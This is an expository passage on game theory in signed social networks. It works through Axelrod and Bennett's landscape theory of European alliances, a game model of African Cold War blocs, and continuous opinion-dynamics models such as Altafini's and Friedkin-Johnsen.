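The conditions of Theorem 2 are sufficient but not necessary. Indecomposability allows for outsiders who push each member towards wherever it already is, which actual outsiders may be unable to do. Suppose the core of network B has only one outsider, who always plays +1 and whom all four members like with weight 1. The core still fails the test, but the outsider pushes every member towards +1. In every division, some member gains by crossing, so the core always ends in agreement.

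Vanelli and colleagues leave necessary conditions for reachability and stability to future work. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (2025) studies a related model in which opinions change along with actions, but the conditions it establishes on the network concern whether consensus equilibria exist.

They also leave open how to check the conditions efficiently. Checking cohesion takes one sum per member, but a core of n members has $2^{n-1} - 1$ cuts to check, which is 511 for ten members and about 550 billion for forty. An efficient check that works for every core is unlikely to exist. Without outsiders or biases, and with two-way ties of equal strength, a core fails the test exactly when its members can be split into two groups so that each member has at least as many neighbours in its own group as in the other. *The Satisfactory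 Partition Problem* (2020) recalls that deciding whether a graph has such a split is NP-complete.

No such split exists when all ties lead to one central member or when every pair has a tie. Rings of four or more members always have one, and so do trees that are not stars. There is also a fast way to check for a split when members fall into a few types and those of each type have the same neighbours.

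The example of the seven friends suggests a quick test that can show a core is indecomposable but cannot show that it is not. For a core without biases, we start with one member and keep adding any member who has more than half of its total tie strength, including ties to outsiders, with those already added. If everyone gets in, the core is indecomposable. This is because, in any cut, the first member added from the side opposite the starting member has more than half of its strength across the cut, so it crosses. The six-player network's core fails this test from every starting member, even though it passes the full check of seven cuts.

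The theorems also don't specify how long play takes. The lemma guarantees a short path, but players who take turns at random may not follow it. The proof by Arditti and colleagues shows only that, from any position, a group of n members has at least a $1/n^n$ chance of following such a path. The average number of switches before agreement is therefore at most $n \times n^n$, which is 1,024 for four members and 100 billion for ten. Real play is probably much faster, but the proof does not show this.

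The outsiders can take even longer to settle. Suppose the two enemies' outsiders are the 164 players whose play lasts about 21 billion moves. The enemies split into opposite camps as soon as one of them takes a turn, but the whole network reaches equilibrium only after the outsiders have made all their moves.

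## States choosing between two blocs: Europe in the 1930s and Africa in the Cold War

In the games so far, we chose the ties for illustration. Two studies estimate the ties between real states and then work out which divisions into two blocs would be equilibria. *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (Axelrod and Bennett, 1993) does this for Europe before the Second World War, and *Did the Cold War Produce Development Clusters in Africa?* (Castaneda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues, 2021) does it for Africa. Both studies give every state a choice of exactly two blocs, and neither requires the network of ties to be balanced.

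### Landscape theory

In Axelrod and Bennett's model, each pair of states i and j has a propensity $p_{ij}$ to work together. It is positive if the two get on, negative if they have more grounds for conflict, and the same in both directions. Each state also has a size $s_i > 0$. For a division X of the states into two blocs, let $d_{ij}(X)$ be 0 if i and j are in the same bloc and 1 if they are in different ones. The frustration of state i is

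$$F_i(X) = \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\, p_{ij}\, d_{ij}(X) .$$

A state's frustration rises when a friend is in the other bloc and falls when an enemy is there. Each relationship is weighted by the other state's size, so a quarrel with a great power counts for more than one with a small neighbour.

A state changes blocs if this lowers its frustration. Axelrod and Bennett assume that it judges each possible partner separately, without regard to that partner's relations with others, and that states move one at a time and never in concert. They define the energy of a division as the size-weighted sum of all frustrations,

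$$E(X) = \sum_i s_i F_i(X) .$$

The theory is named after a landscape in which each point is a division of the states into two blocs and its height is that division's energy. When one state switches blocs, the division moves to a neighbouring point, and self-interested moves always lead downhill. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* restates this as a game. The points where play can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria, and play always reaches one as long as no state that wants to move has to wait for ever.

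We have measured the strength of the ties that a division fails to satisfy. For each state, Axelrod and Bennett's "frustration" differs from this only by a constant, the total strength of the state's hostile ties, so a state that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount.

### The same model as a signed game

Let $x_i = \pm 1$ stand for the bloc that state i chooses. Then $d_{ij} = (1 - x_i x_j)/2$, and the frustration formula becomes

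$$-2F_i = x_i \sum_j s_j p_{ij}\, x_j \;-\; \sum_j s_j p_{ij} .$$

The last sum does not depend on any state's choice, so a state that minimises its frustration is playing the signed game with weights $W_{ij} = s_j p_{ij}$ and no bias.

These weights are not equal in both directions. If a state of size 10 and a state of size 1 have a propensity of −1, the tie has weight −10 for the small state and −1 for the large one. The potential function of the earlier sections needs equal weights, but we can restore them by multiplying all of state i's weights by its own size $s_i$. This changes none of its best responses. The new weights are $s_i s_j p_{ij}$, which are the same in both directions, and the potential function is

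$$\Phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} s_i s_j p_{ij}\, x_i x_j .$$

The energy E is a constant minus Φ. If a state's move lowers its frustration by δ, the energy falls by $2 s_i \delta$. This is why Axelrod and Bennett weight each state's frustration by its size a second time when they add up the energy.

Differences in size cannot produce every pattern of unequal weights. We saw earlier that three mutual enemies have no equilibrium if each has a weight of −2 towards the next player and −1 towards the previous one. Those weights multiply to −8 in one direction round the triangle and to −1 in the other. When weights come from sizes, a large state matters more to all its neighbours in the same proportion. Both products then equal $s_1 s_2 s_3\, p_{12}\, p_{23}\, p_{31}$, so the players cannot keep switching camps endlessly in this way.

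### Seventeen European states

Axelrod and Bennett applied the model to seventeen states: the five European great powers (Germany, Italy, France, Britain and the Soviet Union) and twelve others that had each signed a defence or neutrality pact with at least one of them. They left out Spain, which was in a civil war, and Belgium, which had withdrawn from its agreement with France by 1936. They took each state's size from an index that combines six measures of population, industry and military power.

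Hatamian, in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, describes how they scored the propensities. Five factors count equally:

- A recent ethnic conflict, a border disagreement and a recent history of war each subtract 1.
- Governments of the same type (democratic, fascist or communist) add 1, and governments of different types subtract 1.
- Religion adds 1 for a shared denomination and subtracts 1 for a difference between Christian, Muslim and atheist. These scores are weighted by the shares of each population.

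Suppose a fascist state is 60% Catholic and 40% Protestant, and has a border dispute with a wholly Catholic democracy. Religion contributes 0.6, because two different Christian denominations score 0. The difference in government and the border dispute each contribute −1, so the propensity is −1.4.

Three of the five factors can only lower a propensity, and more pairs of states tend towards hostility than towards friendship. Castaneda Dower and colleagues, who obtained the matrix from Axelrod, counted 49 negative propensities, 23 positive ones and 64 of zero among the 136 pairs.

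Seventeen states can form 65,536 different divisions, counting a division and its mirror image as one, which is few enough to compute the energy of each. With data for 1936, Axelrod and Bennett found two stable divisions. The one with the lower energy sets Britain, France, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Greece, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia against Germany, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. If states keep making moves that lower the energy, 47,945 of the possible starting points lead to this division and the other 17,591 lead to the alternative. Judged by the sides that states took in the war, the lower-energy division puts only Poland and Portugal in the wrong bloc.

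Hatamian reran the model on the original data and lists an alternative in which Greece, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia oppose the other fourteen states. Only Britain, France, Czechoslovakia and Denmark change sides between these two divisions, so the model did not settle whether the democracies would stand with the Soviet Union or against it in 1936. Hatamian also lists a third stable division, which Axelrod and Bennett do not report, in which France and Czechoslovakia join the Soviet side and Britain and Denmark join the German side.

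With data for 1938, Axelrod and Bennett found only one stable division, and by 1939 Poland had moved to the British side and Portugal was the only state out of place. (Hatamian again lists one more stable division for 1939, in which the Soviet Union, Greece, Yugoslavia and Poland face everybody else.)

Only 154 of the 65,536 divisions misplace two states or fewer. A random division would therefore do as well as the 1936 result about once in 426 tries, and as well as the 1939 result about once in 3,641. But chance is a weak baseline. A historian who knew only that Germany and France were enemies could have placed several of the smaller states. Axelrod and Bennett also chose the five factors after the war, though they weighted them equally and so had no weights to tune.

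The observed sides are not clear-cut either. Hatamian says that Axelrod and Bennett coded them by who invaded or declared war on whom. Germany and the Soviet Union, which the model put in opposite blocs, both invaded Poland in September 1939, so Hatamian doubts that the model's 1936 placement of Poland was a mistake.

### If every state were equally hostile

To see how much work the propensities do, Axelrod and Bennett also set all of them to −1. Each state then wants only to be in the bloc with the smaller combined size, not counting itself. Let the heavier bloc have total size A and the lighter one total size B. No member of the lighter bloc wants to leave. A member i of the heavier bloc compares the $A - s_i$ it has for company now with the B it would have after moving, and stays if

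$$A - s_i \leq B .$$

A division is therefore stable exactly when the difference in weight between the blocs, A − B, is no larger than the weight of the heavier bloc's smallest member.

This is a pure balance of power, and 209 of the 65,536 divisions satisfy it. If the states had also been the same size, all 24,310 divisions into eight and nine would have been stable. Unequal sizes thus reduce the number of stable divisions to 209, and the actual propensities reduce it to two in 1936 and one in 1938.

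### Firms choosing a technical standard

Axelrod and Bennett tested their model a second time, with three co-authors, in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). In 1988, nine computer companies had to choose between two alliances that sponsored rival versions of the Unix operating system. In the model, a firm gains from the combined size of its alliance and loses from having rivals in it, especially close ones. The tie between two firms is negative if the harm from rivalry outweighs the benefit of size, and positive otherwise. Nine firms can be divided between two alliances in 256 ways, and the model predicted the divisions that were Nash equilibria. One of these placed most of the firms in the alliance they had actually joined. The test extends the model beyond war, but it needed a new formula for the ties, and with only nine firms it is hard to rule out a lucky match.

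### Galam's objection

The physicist Galam (1998), in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*, objected that Axelrod and Bennett's equations did not support their conclusions. Axelrod and Bennett attributed instability to frustration between the parties, but Galam argued that their fitted model contains no frustration. He identified it with the Mattis spin glass, a model of a magnet that looks disordered but becomes perfectly ordered after a change of variables.

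That change of variables is switching, and a network is balanced if switching can make all its ties friendly. Galam's claim amounts to saying that the European network was balanced. If it was, the spanning-tree test would find the best division from the signs alone, and we would need the sizes and the energy landscape only to explain why play sometimes ends in a different division.

The comment mentions the "existence of just two energy minima" and cites a 1996 article by Galam for the demonstration. The number of minima cannot show whether a network is balanced. The balanced six-player network with hostile ties of weight −1 has two stable divisions, while the unbalanced triangle of unequal enemies has only one.

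By Hatamian's figures, the 1939 network was not balanced. In a balanced network, some division into two camps satisfies every tie, which gives Φ its highest possible value, so any division with the highest Φ must satisfy every tie. The division with the highest Φ for 1939 puts Portugal with Germany and Italy. Portugal's size-weighted propensities add up to +0.195 with that bloc and +0.144 with the British one. Because the British total is also positive, at least one of Portugal's friendly ties crosses between the camps and is left unsatisfied.

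Galam may still have been nearly right, because this tie is weak. For comparison, Italy's propensities towards the British bloc add up to −8.14. Stronger frustration probably came from Poland, which Hatamian describes as caught between two powerful enemies. If Germany and the Soviet Union were also enemies of each other, the three countries formed Heider's all-hostile triad.

In *Response to Galam's Comment* (1998), Axelrod and Bennett pointed to how well the model's predictions had compared with reality. According to Hatamian, they attributed the criticism mainly to misunderstandings and terminology. Hatamian agrees, since "frustration" in their work means one state's discomfort, whereas in physics it means that no arrangement can satisfy every tie. This settles the dispute over the word, but whether the network was balanced is a factual question that can be answered from the Portuguese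 figures.

### A neutral camp

Galam also objected to the restriction to two camps. Hatamian addressed this objection because Portugal, the one state that the model misplaced in 1939, was neutral. The extended model adds a neutral camp. The two hostile blocs are still at distance 1 from each other, and the neutral camp is at a smaller distance d from both.

Consider a state whose size-weighted propensities add up to a for the bloc it prefers and b for the other, both positive. If it joins the preferred bloc, its frustration is b, because it opposes friends whose combined weight is b. If it stays neutral, its frustration is d(a + b). Neutrality is therefore better when

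$$d < \frac{b}{a+b} .$$

The right-hand side is at most ½, so a neutral camp exactly halfway between the blocs attracts no state of this kind. For Portugal in 1939, the right-hand side is 0.144/0.339, or about 0.42. In Hatamian's calculations, Portugal was alone in the neutral camp for values of d up to 0.44, and every other state stayed where Axelrod and Bennett had put it.

Two countries outside the original seventeen show the limits of this repair. Sweden also leaned towards both blocs, but so unevenly (0.675 against 0.129) that the model made it neutral only when d was below 0.16, and otherwise put it on the German side. The model put Switzerland firmly in the British bloc. The model's neutral states are those that like both sides, but a state can stay out of a war for other reasons. For a state that dislikes both sides to be neutral, d would have to be above ½, and Hatamian found that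 results in that range depended heavily on the exact value of d.

Hatamian also kept the two blocs as they were and multiplied each propensity by $e^{-r/\lambda}$, where r is the physical distance between the two states. The weights remain equal in both directions, so a potential function still exists. For values of λ above 2,600 kilometres, the predictions did not change. Between 1,200 and 2,600 kilometres, only Portugal moved, this time to the British side, and below 1,200 kilometres Romania moved as well. Below 800 kilometres the model no longer gave a clear prediction, because many divisions were stable.

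Hatamian treats the width of that range as evidence that the model is robust. The width does show that how the other countries divide doesn't depend on fine details, but it is weaker evidence about Portugal, because two unrelated changes put Portugal in different places and each counts as an improvement.

### Forty-seven African states

Castaneda Dower and colleagues wanted to measure which African countries leaned East or West without relying on hindsight. Countries' observed loyalties were unstable. Ghana leaned towards the Soviet Union under its first president, Kwame Nkrumah, then turned to the West after a coup removed him in 1966. The researchers therefore left out the superpowers and modelled how the continent would have split if each country had cared only about which other African countries were in its bloc.

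For each pair of countries, the study averages six measures of distance. Two of them record whether the countries lack a common border and whether they lack a common coloniser. The others are geographic, genetic, linguistic and religious distance. The propensity is minus this average, so

$$p_{ij} = -d_{ij} \leq 0 ,$$

where $d_{ij}$ now stands for the distance between two countries and not for a comparison of their blocs. A country's payoff is the sum of $s_j p_{ij}$ over the other members of its bloc, with sizes from the same kind of index as in the European study. Up to a constant, this is again a signed game with weights $s_j p_{ij}$, but now no tie is friendly. Every country would rather be apart from every other, and similar countries merely mind each other less.

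When all ties are hostile, the division with the highest Φ is a maximum cut. Each country can choose either bloc, which gives $2^{47}$ combinations, or about 141 trillion. This is too many to check one by one, so Castaneda Dower and colleagues found the exact maximum by branch and bound. The program repeatedly splits the problem into two halves, one where a chosen pair of countries must be together and one where they must be apart. For each half, it computes an upper bound, a value of Φ that no division in that half can exceed. It discards the half if this bound is lower than the Φ of the best division already found.

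The best division has 24 countries in one bloc and 23 in the other, and it splits Africa roughly into north and south. The northern bloc includes Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali and Nigeria, and the southern bloc includes Angola, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia.

### Moves by groups of states

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone. Castaneda Dower and colleagues argue that groups of African states had many chances to realign together, so they look for a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players of any size can switch together and all gain. The group may include members of both blocs who change places. A single player counts as a group, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

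Many games have no such equilibrium, but a signed game with a potential function Φ always does, because any profile that maximizes Φ is one. To prove this, we use the symmetric weights $V_{ij} = s_i s_j p_{ij}$. Rescaling a state's payoff by its size does not change whether the state gains from a move. Suppose a group K switches sides together.

1. A tie between two members of K keeps its status. Both ends have switched, so two members who were together are still together and two who were apart are still apart.
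2. A tie between two players outside K keeps its status because neither has moved.
3. A tie between a member and a non-member reverses. If it was satisfied, it is now frustrated, and the other way round.

Each member's gain therefore comes only from its ties to non-members. Each of those ties has one end in K, so adding up the members' gains counts it once, as Φ does. This gives

$$\sum_{i \in K} (\text{gain of } i) \;=\; -2 \sum_{i \in K} \sum_{j \notin K} V_{ij}\, x_i x_j \;=\; \Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before}) .$$

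If every member gained, Φ would rise, which is impossible if Φ was already at its maximum. This argument holds whatever the signs of the ties, and also when members have biases, because a member's bias adds the same amount to its gain and to the change in Φ.

In the balanced six-player network with hostile ties of weight −1, the profile in which everybody plays +1 is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong equilibrium, because all members of a camp gain by switching together. The two-camp profile is a strong equilibrium because it gives every player the highest possible payoff.

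The converse of the theorem fails, since a group's gains can add up to a positive number while one of its members loses. Castaneda Dower and colleagues give an example with four equally large players. Players 2 and 3 have a propensity of 1,000, players 1 and 4 have −1,000, players 1 and 2 have 2, and players 3 and 4 have 1. Players 2 and 3 must be together and players 1 and 4 apart, so the only open question is which of 1 and 4 joins the pair. Φ is higher if player 1 does. But if player 4 is already there, changing places would cost it its small gain from player 3, and it refuses. Moving the pair across to player 1 instead would cost player 3 the same small gain. Both divisions are strong Nash equilibria. (The four players form a cycle with one hostile tie, the same pattern of signs as in the unbalanced version of Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev's network.)

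The proof works only with two blocs. With three, two enemies who start in different blocs can both move to the third and end up together, so a tie inside the group can change status. This changes both members' payoffs, but Φ counts the tie only once, so the members' gains no longer add up to the change in Φ. *A Game-theoretical Model of the Landscape Theory* (Le Breton, Shapoval and Weber, 2021) allows any number of blocs and proves that there is always an equilibrium that withstands joint moves countries carry out gradually. This requirement is stronger than Nash equilibrium and weaker than strong Nash equilibrium.

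### Eighty-six equilibria

To see what else could have happened in Africa, Castaneda Dower and colleagues searched for other equilibria. They ran an approximate method for maximum cuts 10,000 times, each time letting countries switch blocs one by one until none wanted to. This produced 86 Nash equilibria. They then tested each equilibrium to see how large a group of countries switching together it could withstand.

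| Size of group that may move together | Equilibria that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 |
| up to 2 | 9 |
| up to 3 | 4 |
| up to 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 2 |
| up to 8 or more | 1 |

The last remaining equilibrium is the maximum cut. The search may have missed some equilibria, so the table does not rule out another strong one. It does show that the ordinary Nash condition leaves many divisions stable when all ties are hostile, as in the European variant with 209 stable divisions. Allowing pairs of countries to act together eliminates nine-tenths of the listed equilibria.

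### How well the African division fits

The model does not identify which bloc is Western, so Castaneda Dower and colleagues labeled the blocs using votes in the United Nations General Assembly, leaving out those on which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed. From 1960 to 1991, countries in the southern bloc voted with the United States 1.5 percentage points more often than those in the northern bloc, against an average of 15.5%. They therefore call the southern bloc pseudo-Western and the northern one pseudo-Eastern.

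Since the labels come from the votes, only the size of the difference is evidence for the theory, not its direction. Castaneda Dower and colleagues found that the difference was larger than more than 90% of those produced by 1,000 random divisions of the continent. But some of the random differences were negative, and swapping the labels of those divisions, as the researchers were free to do for their own, would have made them positive. If the random differences are spread evenly around zero, as many as a fifth of the random divisions could have matched the chosen one after relabelling. The chosen division did have a larger effect on votes than any of the other eight equilibria that withstand moves by pairs.

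The difference also shrank over time, from 7.5 percentage points in the 1960s to 2.4 in the 1970s and practically zero in the 1980s. Castaneda Dower and colleagues had expected a stronger influence in the early years, which is consistent with these figures. In the 1980s, the last decade of the Cold War, the division doesn't help predict how African states voted.

Other comparisons support this division less well. As a historian would expect, Kenya, Liberia and South Africa are in the pseudo-Western bloc and Algeria, Guinea and Libya are in the pseudo-Eastern one, but Angola and Mozambique are unexpectedly in the same bloc as South Africa. The division is also uncorrelated with an earlier one based on arms purchases from the superpowers.

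In 1961, 27 African countries formed two groups, the Casablanca group, aligned with the East, and the Monrovia group, which had ties with the West. Six of the seven Casablanca countries are in the pseudo-Eastern bloc, but so are 15 of the 20 Monrovia countries. When Castaneda Dower and colleagues ran the game again with only these 27 countries, the best division put at most 16 of them with the right partners. Dividing the countries by coin toss, then labelling the two groups to give the best match, gets between 15 and 16 right on average. The researchers acknowledge the poor fit and suggest, among other explanations, that the countries were considering the whole continent when they chose.

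The study's main purpose was to test whether the blocs developed differently after the Cold War. The published version, *Did the Cold War produce development clusters in Africa?* (Castañeda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026), reports no difference in income, but more inequality, financial development and democracy in the Western bloc, and less infrastructure. These differences could also come from features that countries in a bloc share, because the model groups countries that are close to one another, speak related languages and had the same coloniser. The 2021 version checked this by adding eleven background variables to its regressions one at a time. The finding on inequality held every time, but the findings on democracy and electricity supply changed in sign or statistical significance with seven of the eleven.

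### Two blocs without balance

The African network is about as far from balance as a network can be. If all 47 countries have hostile ties with one another, every one of the 16,215 triangles among them is negative. If the ties were also equally strong, the best division would satisfy 552 ties and frustrate 529, the most that any choice of signs could frustrate among 47 players. The game still has a unique best division into two blocs, and no group of countries could gain by switching sides. But any division would look like two blocs, because every country had to pick one of two sides.

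Even the signs of the ties depend on a convention. Castaneda Dower and colleagues note that they could have defined the propensity as a constant c minus the distance, which would make some ties friendly. The constant raises each country's payoff by c times the combined size of its partners, so larger blocs become more attractive as c grows. Once c exceeds the greatest distance in the data, all ties are friendly, the network is balanced with one camp empty, and the division with the highest Φ puts the whole continent in one bloc. The distances rank pairs of countries by similarity, but they don't determine where ties turn from friendly to hostile, and balance depends on that point.

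Axelrod and Bennett's scoring has a more natural zero, since a border dispute is in itself a reason for conflict. Their network was also much closer to balance, judging by Portugal's small share of the energy. The evidence for this is how little tie strength the best division leaves unsatisfied. The sorting of seventeen states into two blocs is not evidence of balance, because the model allows no other outcome.

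Allowing a third camp can change the result, as it did when Portugal moved to Hatamian's neutral camp. Many African governments joined the Non-Aligned Movement, which rejected both superpowers' blocs. Castaneda Dower and colleagues left open whether two groups or three better describe African states' votes at the United Nations.

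## Opinions on a continuous scale

Hatamian's neutral camp gave states a third option besides the two blocs. Opinions usually allow many more, since a person can support a proposal strongly, mildly or hardly at all. We now let each player choose any number, with positive numbers for support, negative numbers for opposition and zero for neutrality. The ties stay fixed. Each player wants its number to be close to its friends' numbers and to the negatives of its enemies' numbers.

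### The best response is a signed average

Write $s_{ij}$ for the sign of $W_{ij}$. Player i pays the cost

$$c_i(x) = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,(x_i - s_{ij}x_j)^2 .$$

If an enemy holds the opinion 0.4, the ideal position with respect to that enemy is −0.4. To find the best response, we set the derivative of the cost with respect to $x_i$ to zero, which gives

$$x_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\sum_j W_{ij}x_j ,$$

where $w_i$ is again the total strength of player i's ties. This is a weighted average in which enemies' opinions count in reverse. If Ann has a friend at 0.8 (weight 3) and an enemy at 0.4 (weight −1), her best response is (2.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.5.

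Each squared term expands to $x_i^2 + x_j^2 - 2s_{ij}x_ix_j$. If players could choose only +1 and −1, the first two terms would be constant, and player $i$ would lower the cost by raising $x_i\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, which is the payoff of the signed game without bias. The two games therefore differ only in the choices they allow.

The control theorist Claudio Altafini studied the corresponding process in continuous time. In the model of Altafini (2013), in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions*, opinions move according to

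$$\dot{x}_i = -\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,(x_i - s_{ij}x_j) .$$

Each person's opinion moves in the direction that lowers their own cost, and it moves faster the further it is from their best response. Opinions stay constant only when everyone is playing a best response, so the resting points of this process are the Nash equilibria of the game.

### Balance or zero

Suppose that the network is connected and its ties are two-way and equal. At an equilibrium, $\sum_j |W_{ij}|(x_i - s_{ij}x_j) = 0$ for every player i. We multiply this equation by $x_i$ and add up over all players. Each tie appears twice, once from each end, and the two contributions combine into a square:

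$$\sum_{\text{ties } ij} |W_{ij}|\,(x_i - s_{ij}x_j)^2 = 0 .$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so every tie must be satisfied exactly. Friends then hold the same opinion and enemies hold opposite ones, and since the network is connected, all opinions have the same size. An unbalanced network contains a negative cycle, and following the ties around it reverses the starting player's opinion. That opinion must equal its own negative, so it is zero, and so is everyone else's. In a balanced network, one camp can hold any value C and the other −C.

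Altafini proved that opinions always reach one of these equilibria, determined by where they start. In a balanced network, if we reverse the signs of one camp's starting opinions, the unweighted average over all members is the other camp's final opinion. In one of Altafini's examples, players 1 and 2 are friends (weight 1) and both are enemies of player 3 (weights −2 and −4). If they start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0, they end at 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. The sizes of the weights affect how quickly the opinions settle, but not their final values. If players 2 and 3 become friends instead, the triangle is unbalanced and all three opinions end at zero.

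An earlier paper, *Dynamics of Opinion Forming in Structurally Balanced Social Networks* (Altafini, 2012), attributes this predictability to the preservation of order. After we relabel one camp, raising one person's starting opinion never lowers anyone's later opinion. This is the continuous counterpart of the property that made the relabelled game supermodular.

Some equilibria of the two-choice game disappear on the continuous scale. In the balanced six-player network with hostile ties of weight −1, it was an equilibrium for all six players to choose +1. On the continuous scale, a player in that profile has two friends and one enemy at 1, so its best response is (2 + 2 − 1)/5 = 0.6. All six opinions then converge to zero, because the two camps' starting opinions cancel in Altafini's average.

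A lasting split is also rare if signs are arbitrary. By Altafini's count, a connected network with n members and m ties is balanced for one in $2^{m-n+1}$ of the possible sign patterns, and under all the others every opinion goes to zero. The balanced share is one in 16 for the six-player network, which has nine ties, and one in 1,024 for six players who all have ties to one another.

### Two enemies and a mutual friend

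Players 1 and 2 are enemies with a tie of −1, and each has a friendly tie of weight e to player 3. With two choices, the enemies can take opposite sides, and player 3 is then indifferent between them. The enemy on the side player 3 doesn't choose gets 1 − e, so the split is an equilibrium for any e up to 1. The enemies are a cohesive core for exactly these values of e.

On the continuous scale, the split is not an equilibrium for any e above 0. If the enemies start at 1 and −1 and their friend at 0, player 1's best response is 1/(1 + e), which is less than 1, and player 2's is −1/(1 + e). If they respond at the same time, both opinions shrink by this factor in every round, and all three players' opinions converge to 0. Unlike in the two-choice game, where a weak pull the wrong way doesn't change a player's choice, every pull here shifts a player's opinion a little, and the shifts accumulate.

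In Altafini's model, a network that is only slightly unbalanced can look polarised for a long time before its opinions fade. With e = 0.01, the split halves about every 69 units of time, while two enemies on their own halve their distance from being exact opposites in about a third of a unit.

When everyone's opinion is zero, no player incurs a cost, because the reverse of an enemy's neutral opinion is also neutral. Two enemies with no opinion are therefore as content as two enemies whose opinions are far apart, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary idea of hostility.

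### Closed groups and their followers

When ties can run one way, a balanced group can stay split inside an unbalanced network. Xia, Cao and Johansson (2016), in *Structural Balance and Opinion Separation in Trust–Mistrust Social Networks*, considered a closed group whose members all influence one another, directly or indirectly, and are not influenced by anyone outside it. They assumed that the group influences everyone else, directly or indirectly. If the group is balanced and contains a hostile tie, its two camps settle at opposite opinions, C and −C, and everyone else settles somewhere between. If the group is unbalanced, all opinions in the network go to zero.

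To prove this, Xia and colleagues gave each person a mirror image who always holds the opposite opinion. Moving towards the reverse of an enemy's opinion is the same as moving towards the enemy's mirror image, so the doubled network has only friendly ties. In a balanced closed group, the doubled network splits into two separate pieces, each made up of one camp and the mirror images of the other, and each piece reaches agreement separately. In an unbalanced group, the doubled network is connected, so all its members agree, including each person with their own mirror image, which is possible only if every opinion is zero.

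Followers cannot end up more extreme than the closed group. A follower's opinion is a signed average, so its size is at most the average size of the opinions the follower listens to. If the most extreme follower were beyond C, everyone that follower listens to would have to be equally extreme, and so would everyone they listen to. This chain eventually reaches the closed group, where nobody is beyond C, which is a contradiction.

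For example, let players 1 and 2 be enemies who ignore everyone else and have settled at 0.6 and −0.6. Player 3 likes player 1 with weight 2 and player 2 with weight 1, so it ends at (1.2 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2. Player 4 dislikes player 3, has no other ties and ends at −0.2. The whole network is unbalanced, yet it holds four different opinions. But if player 1 gives player 3 any weight, player 3 joins the closed group, the group becomes unbalanced, and all four opinions go to zero. In the two-choice game, members of a cohesive core could give outsiders up to half of their tie strength. On a continuous scale, a follower can influence the group without driving its opinions to zero only if the enlarged group is still balanced.

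A network may also contain several closed groups, each with its own C. Opinions in a balanced network can therefore form several clusters if no group reaches everybody (*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, 2018).

Xia and colleagues extended their results to ties that change over time, where balance at every moment is not enough to keep opinions apart. Suppose Ann and Ben are friends on one day and enemies on the next. Each day, they both average their own opinion with the other's if they are friends, or with the negative of the other's if they are enemies. On the first day they both reach some value m, and on the second each averages m with −m and gets zero. Their ties are balanced on both days, as a single pair's always are, but no division into camps fits both days. Opinions stay apart only if the same two camps fit the ties throughout.

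### Private opinions

In the game so far, players care only about other people's opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a private opinion $p_i$ that never changes, and Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, read it as a game. Player i's cost gains the term $(x_i - p_i)^2$, and the best response becomes

$$x_i = \frac{p_i + \sum_j W_{ij}x_j}{1 + w_i} .$$

Bindel and colleagues studied friendly ties only. The game then has a unique Nash equilibrium, which repeated averaging reaches, but people compromise too little because they ignore the discomfort their stubbornness causes their friends. Take three people in a row with private opinions 0, ½ and 1. In equilibrium the outer two move to ¼ and ¾, and the three costs total 3/8. Moving to ⅓ and ⅔ would lower the total to 1/3. The ratio of the two totals is 9/8, which Bindel and colleagues proved is the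 maximum for any network with two-way ties. Their proof relies only on the tie costs adding up to a sum of squares. Hostile ties don't change that, so the bound also holds for signed networks, balanced or not. With one-way ties there is no such bound. If n − 1 people with private opinion 0 all follow a leader with private opinion 1, their total cost is (n − 1)/2, but if the leader moved to 0, the total would fall to 1.

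Now take two enemies who give their private opinion and their tie equal weight. Player 1's best response is $(p_1 - x_2)/2$, player 2's is $(p_2 - x_1)/2$, and together these give

$$x_1 = \frac{2p_1 - p_2}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2p_2 - p_1}{3} .$$

If both privately hold 1, both end at ⅓, so they still agree, but more mildly. If the private opinions are 1 and 0, the players end at ⅔ and −⅓, so the player who was privately neutral now opposes the proposal. That player's final opinion lies outside the range of the private ones, which could never happen with friendly ties.

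In both cases, the two players' opinions end up as far apart as their private opinions were. This holds for any strength of the hostile tie, because subtracting one best-response equation from the other cancels the tie and leaves $x_1 - x_2 = p_1 - p_2$. The tie only moves the pair's midpoint closer to zero. With more people, the distance can grow. Suppose that two friends with private opinion 1 are both enemies of a third person with private opinion 0, and all weights are 1. The friends end at ¾ and their enemy at −½, so the gap grows from 1 to 1¼. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Signed Friedkin-Johnsen Models*, also found that hostile ties can widen a cleavage. They showed that over a series of discussions, opinions can move apart for a while before reaching a consensus.

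### Recent work on the signed model

If ties are two-way and everyone has a private opinion, the signed model has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the signs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs*, describe this equilibrium using a random walk. At a person with d ties, the walk stops with probability 1/(1 + d) and otherwise follows one of the ties, chosen at random. Its result is the private opinion of the person where it stops, reversed if the walk has crossed an odd number of hostile ties. The average result is the opinion that the starting person expresses in equilibrium. For the two enemies, a walk from player 1 stops at player 1 with probability ⅔ and at player 2 with probability ⅓, which gives the formula above. Zhou and colleagues also designed an algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the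 network, and used it on networks with more than 20 million members.

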